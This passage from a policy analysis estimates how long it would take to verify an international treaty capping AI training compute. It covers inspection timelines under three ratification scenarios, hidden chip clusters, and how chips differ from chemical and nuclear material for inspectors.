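|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips at declared sites | Under 1 year |
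| Joint control of what enters and leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Recognising a chip's task from its power use and similar signs | Under 2 years |
| Secure processors attached to existing chips | 1–3 years |
| Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
| New chips with strong built-in security | 2–5 years, including replacing old ones |

None of these figures includes setting up the organisation that would use the tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly sorts methods by how much preparation they need. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could provide some assurance fairly soon. Governments could probably get around chips' security features and attached monitoring devices until researchers make substantial progress. The paper's goal is also easier to meet than MIRI's, because it is to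 detect the use of thousands of chips for several months.

Koopmanschap and Barten give no start-up deadlines for the proposals they compare. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models its regime on the OPCW, with audits of major data centres and challenge inspections, so the OPCW's timetable is a fair guide to how long such a regime would take to set up.

The hardware has advanced slowly. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips in more than a year. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has since proposed a way to collect raw evidence of what a declared cluster is doing, but it does not cover undeclared chips. Money may not be the main obstacle. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines how a $10 million to $100 million effort could develop a working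 monitoring device, but installing it in major data centres would require substantial cooperation from the chip designers or the data centres' operators.

### A treaty opened for signature on 1 July 2027

The example has three versions. In the first, a preparatory commission works while governments ratify the treaty, as one did for the OPCW. In the second, preparation starts only when the treaty enters into force. Both assume that ratification takes 36 months. Ratification took 20 months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and 51½ months for the Chemical Weapons Convention. START I was signed in 1991 and entered into force in 1994.

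In the third version, the United States, China and a few other countries with many AI chips treat the matter as an emergency. Their agreement takes effect after three months, and they lend inspectors to the new body, as governments did for the UN's inspections in Iraq.

The first figure in brackets is months from signature, and the second is months from entry into force.

| Stage | With a preparatory commission | Without one | A few states, with borrowed experts |
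|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | July 2030 (36, 0) | July 2030 (36, 0) | October 2027 (3, 0) |
| Definitions and procedures ready | July 2030 (36, 0) | July 2031 (48, 12) | October 2027 (3, 0), interim |
| First inspection | September 2030 (38, 2) | July 2032 (60, 24) | December 2027 (5, 2) |
| Main declared data centres inspected | May 2031 (46, 10) | March 2033 (68, 32) | August 2028 (13, 10) |
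| Training runs monitored at those sites | May 2031 (46, 10) | March 2033 (68, 32) | October 2029 (27, 24) |
| All declared sites inspected | July 2034 (84, 48) | July 2035 (96, 60) | April 2030 (33, 30), members only |
| First outside audit | May 2036 (106, 70) | May 2037 (118, 82) | February 2032 (55, 52) |
| Search for undeclared sites finished | No date | No date | No date |

The prepared body's timeline matches the OPCW's for first inspections and for weapons sites. The unprepared body spends a year writing procedures, about as long as the IAEA's members took to finish their model agreement after entry into force. It then needs another year to recruit, equip and train inspectors.

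Full coverage depends on governments as well as inspectors:

**months to cover declared sites = longer of (declarations and national laws, main sites) + remaining sites**

Declarations and laws take 36 months from the day the procedures are ready, roughly as long as they took under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Among a few committed states they take 18 months, about as long as the US Congress took to pass its implementing law after the convention took effect. The remaining sites are assumed to take another 12 months. That may be too short, because the OPCW had not completed a full planned programme after more than five years. The audit comes 22 months later, as in the national example.

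The prepared body and the small group both start inspecting two months after entry into force, but the small group starts 33 months sooner when counted from signature. The preparatory commission brings the first inspection forward by 22 months but full coverage by only 12, because it cannot pass national laws or fill in governments' declarations for them.

The small group's inspectors could count chips and watch doors within months, but they would not have tested equipment for telling a forbidden training run from ordinary use until about October 2029. Under MIRI's draft, operators would have to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors couldn't verify. That is effective, but it could shut down services that millions of people use. The group would also depend on borrowed staff who might soon go home, and it would have no right to inspect anyone outside it. It would be most useful as a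 forerunner to a wider treaty. If that treaty opened for signature on the same day, the group could act as its preparatory commission and hand over inspectors with almost three years' experience.

Ordinary ratification would remove most of this advantage. START I had only two original signatories and still took about three years to enter into force. A similar wait would delay every date in the last column by 33 months.

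### Which delays matter most

Late declarations and slow national laws delay the prepared version most. If every government passed its law and prepared its register before ratifying, the pace would depend on how quickly the body could inspect the main sites. It could then cover all declared sites by May 2032, which is 26 months earlier than the date in the table.

The American law would be harder to write than the one for chemical plants. It would have to let foreign inspectors into private data centres and make some owners of small clusters move their chips into other people's buildings. Scher and colleagues suggest the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. Owners would probably go to court over the amount of compensation, and some might challenge the taking itself.

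Inspector training matters less. The OPCW's first course took 20 weeks, and a preparatory commission can run one while governments are still ratifying. If the unprepared body needed a year to train people instead of five months, it would inspect the main data centres in October 2033 instead of March. It would still cover all declared sites in July 2035, because it would be waiting for declarations until 2034. Finding suitable people may be harder than training them. Technicians can quickly learn to count chips and check seals, but few people could tell from a company's code what a training run is for.

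Faster or slower ratification would shift every date by the same amount. If ratification took as long as it did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the dates for the first two versions would be 16 months earlier. If it took as long as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, they would be 15½ months later. The nuclear test-ban treaty is still not in force after 30 years, which shows that a treaty may never take effect.

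Nobody can give a similar figure for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced as many as they could. Most are probably in ordinary use by small companies. But a government that hid a cluster of 1,000 H100s, a thousandth of that total, could reach MIRI's limit and break the treaty in 12 days. As in Iraq before 1991, inspectors could do everything right at the declared sites and still miss a hidden one.

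The body would therefore have to report how likely it was to have missed a cluster of a given size, and governments would have to decide what risk they could accept. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

### How chips differ from chemicals and nuclear material

New chips should be easier to track than new chemicals. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory they need, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories producing cutting-edge AI chips, while the chemical weapons inspectors had thousands of declared plants to consider. A few dozen resident inspectors could watch every factory. Taiwan's political status would complicate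 this, but the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites there under a three-way agreement with the United States. China's growing chip industry would complicate it more, because it adds factories that only the Chinese government can open to inspectors.

Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material. Each chip is a separate object with an identifying number, so an inspector can check a rack against a register and expect an exact match, which nuclear inspectors rarely get.

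Power use and cooling equipment help inspectors find only large sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, few enough for inspectors to check. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Environmental sampling also can't detect that a chip has been moved.

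Rapid hardware turnover helps inspectors. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for far longer than any treaty has lasted. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden stockpile would gradually become obsolete, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the main search would be needed only once, when the treaty began. Turnover also makes record-keeping harder, because data centres would constantly replace chips that inspectors had just counted.

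Commercial secrecy would probably make the work take longer. For any run above 10²² FLOP, MIRI's draft requires the developer to show officials all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve it in writing. Few companies would willingly let a rival country's officials see that much. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see code might have to live at the site, with restrictions on contacting their own governments, until the secrets are out of date.

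They also describe a less intrusive method, in which operators would divide chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models for users but could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The method might not work for video, which needs faster connections, and new training techniques could defeat it.

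Military and intelligence data centres would probably need individual arrangements, as the Euratom countries' nuclear plants did. The draft allows less access and more reliance on automatic equipment at sensitive sites.

A fixed limit on computing power differs most from limits on chemicals and plutonium in how fast it weakens. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over 36 months of ratification, it would fall by a factor of 27, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP agreed in July 2027 would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² by July 2030 to prevent models of the same ability. Over the small group's three months, the limit would have to drop by only about a quarter.

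That rate could change. MIRI's draft would also ban research into more efficient training, which might slow the decline once the treaty was in force, though not while governments were ratifying it. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up the decline.

Lowering the compute cap would be easy, but enforcing the lower cap would be much harder. The head of MIRI's proposed body could lower the cap immediately for 30 days while the United States and China decided whether to keep the change. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need two years to reach the original cap but only about 27 days to reach the lower one. Inspectors would then have to look for even smaller clusters, and in their schedule, Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone ever to register single chips.
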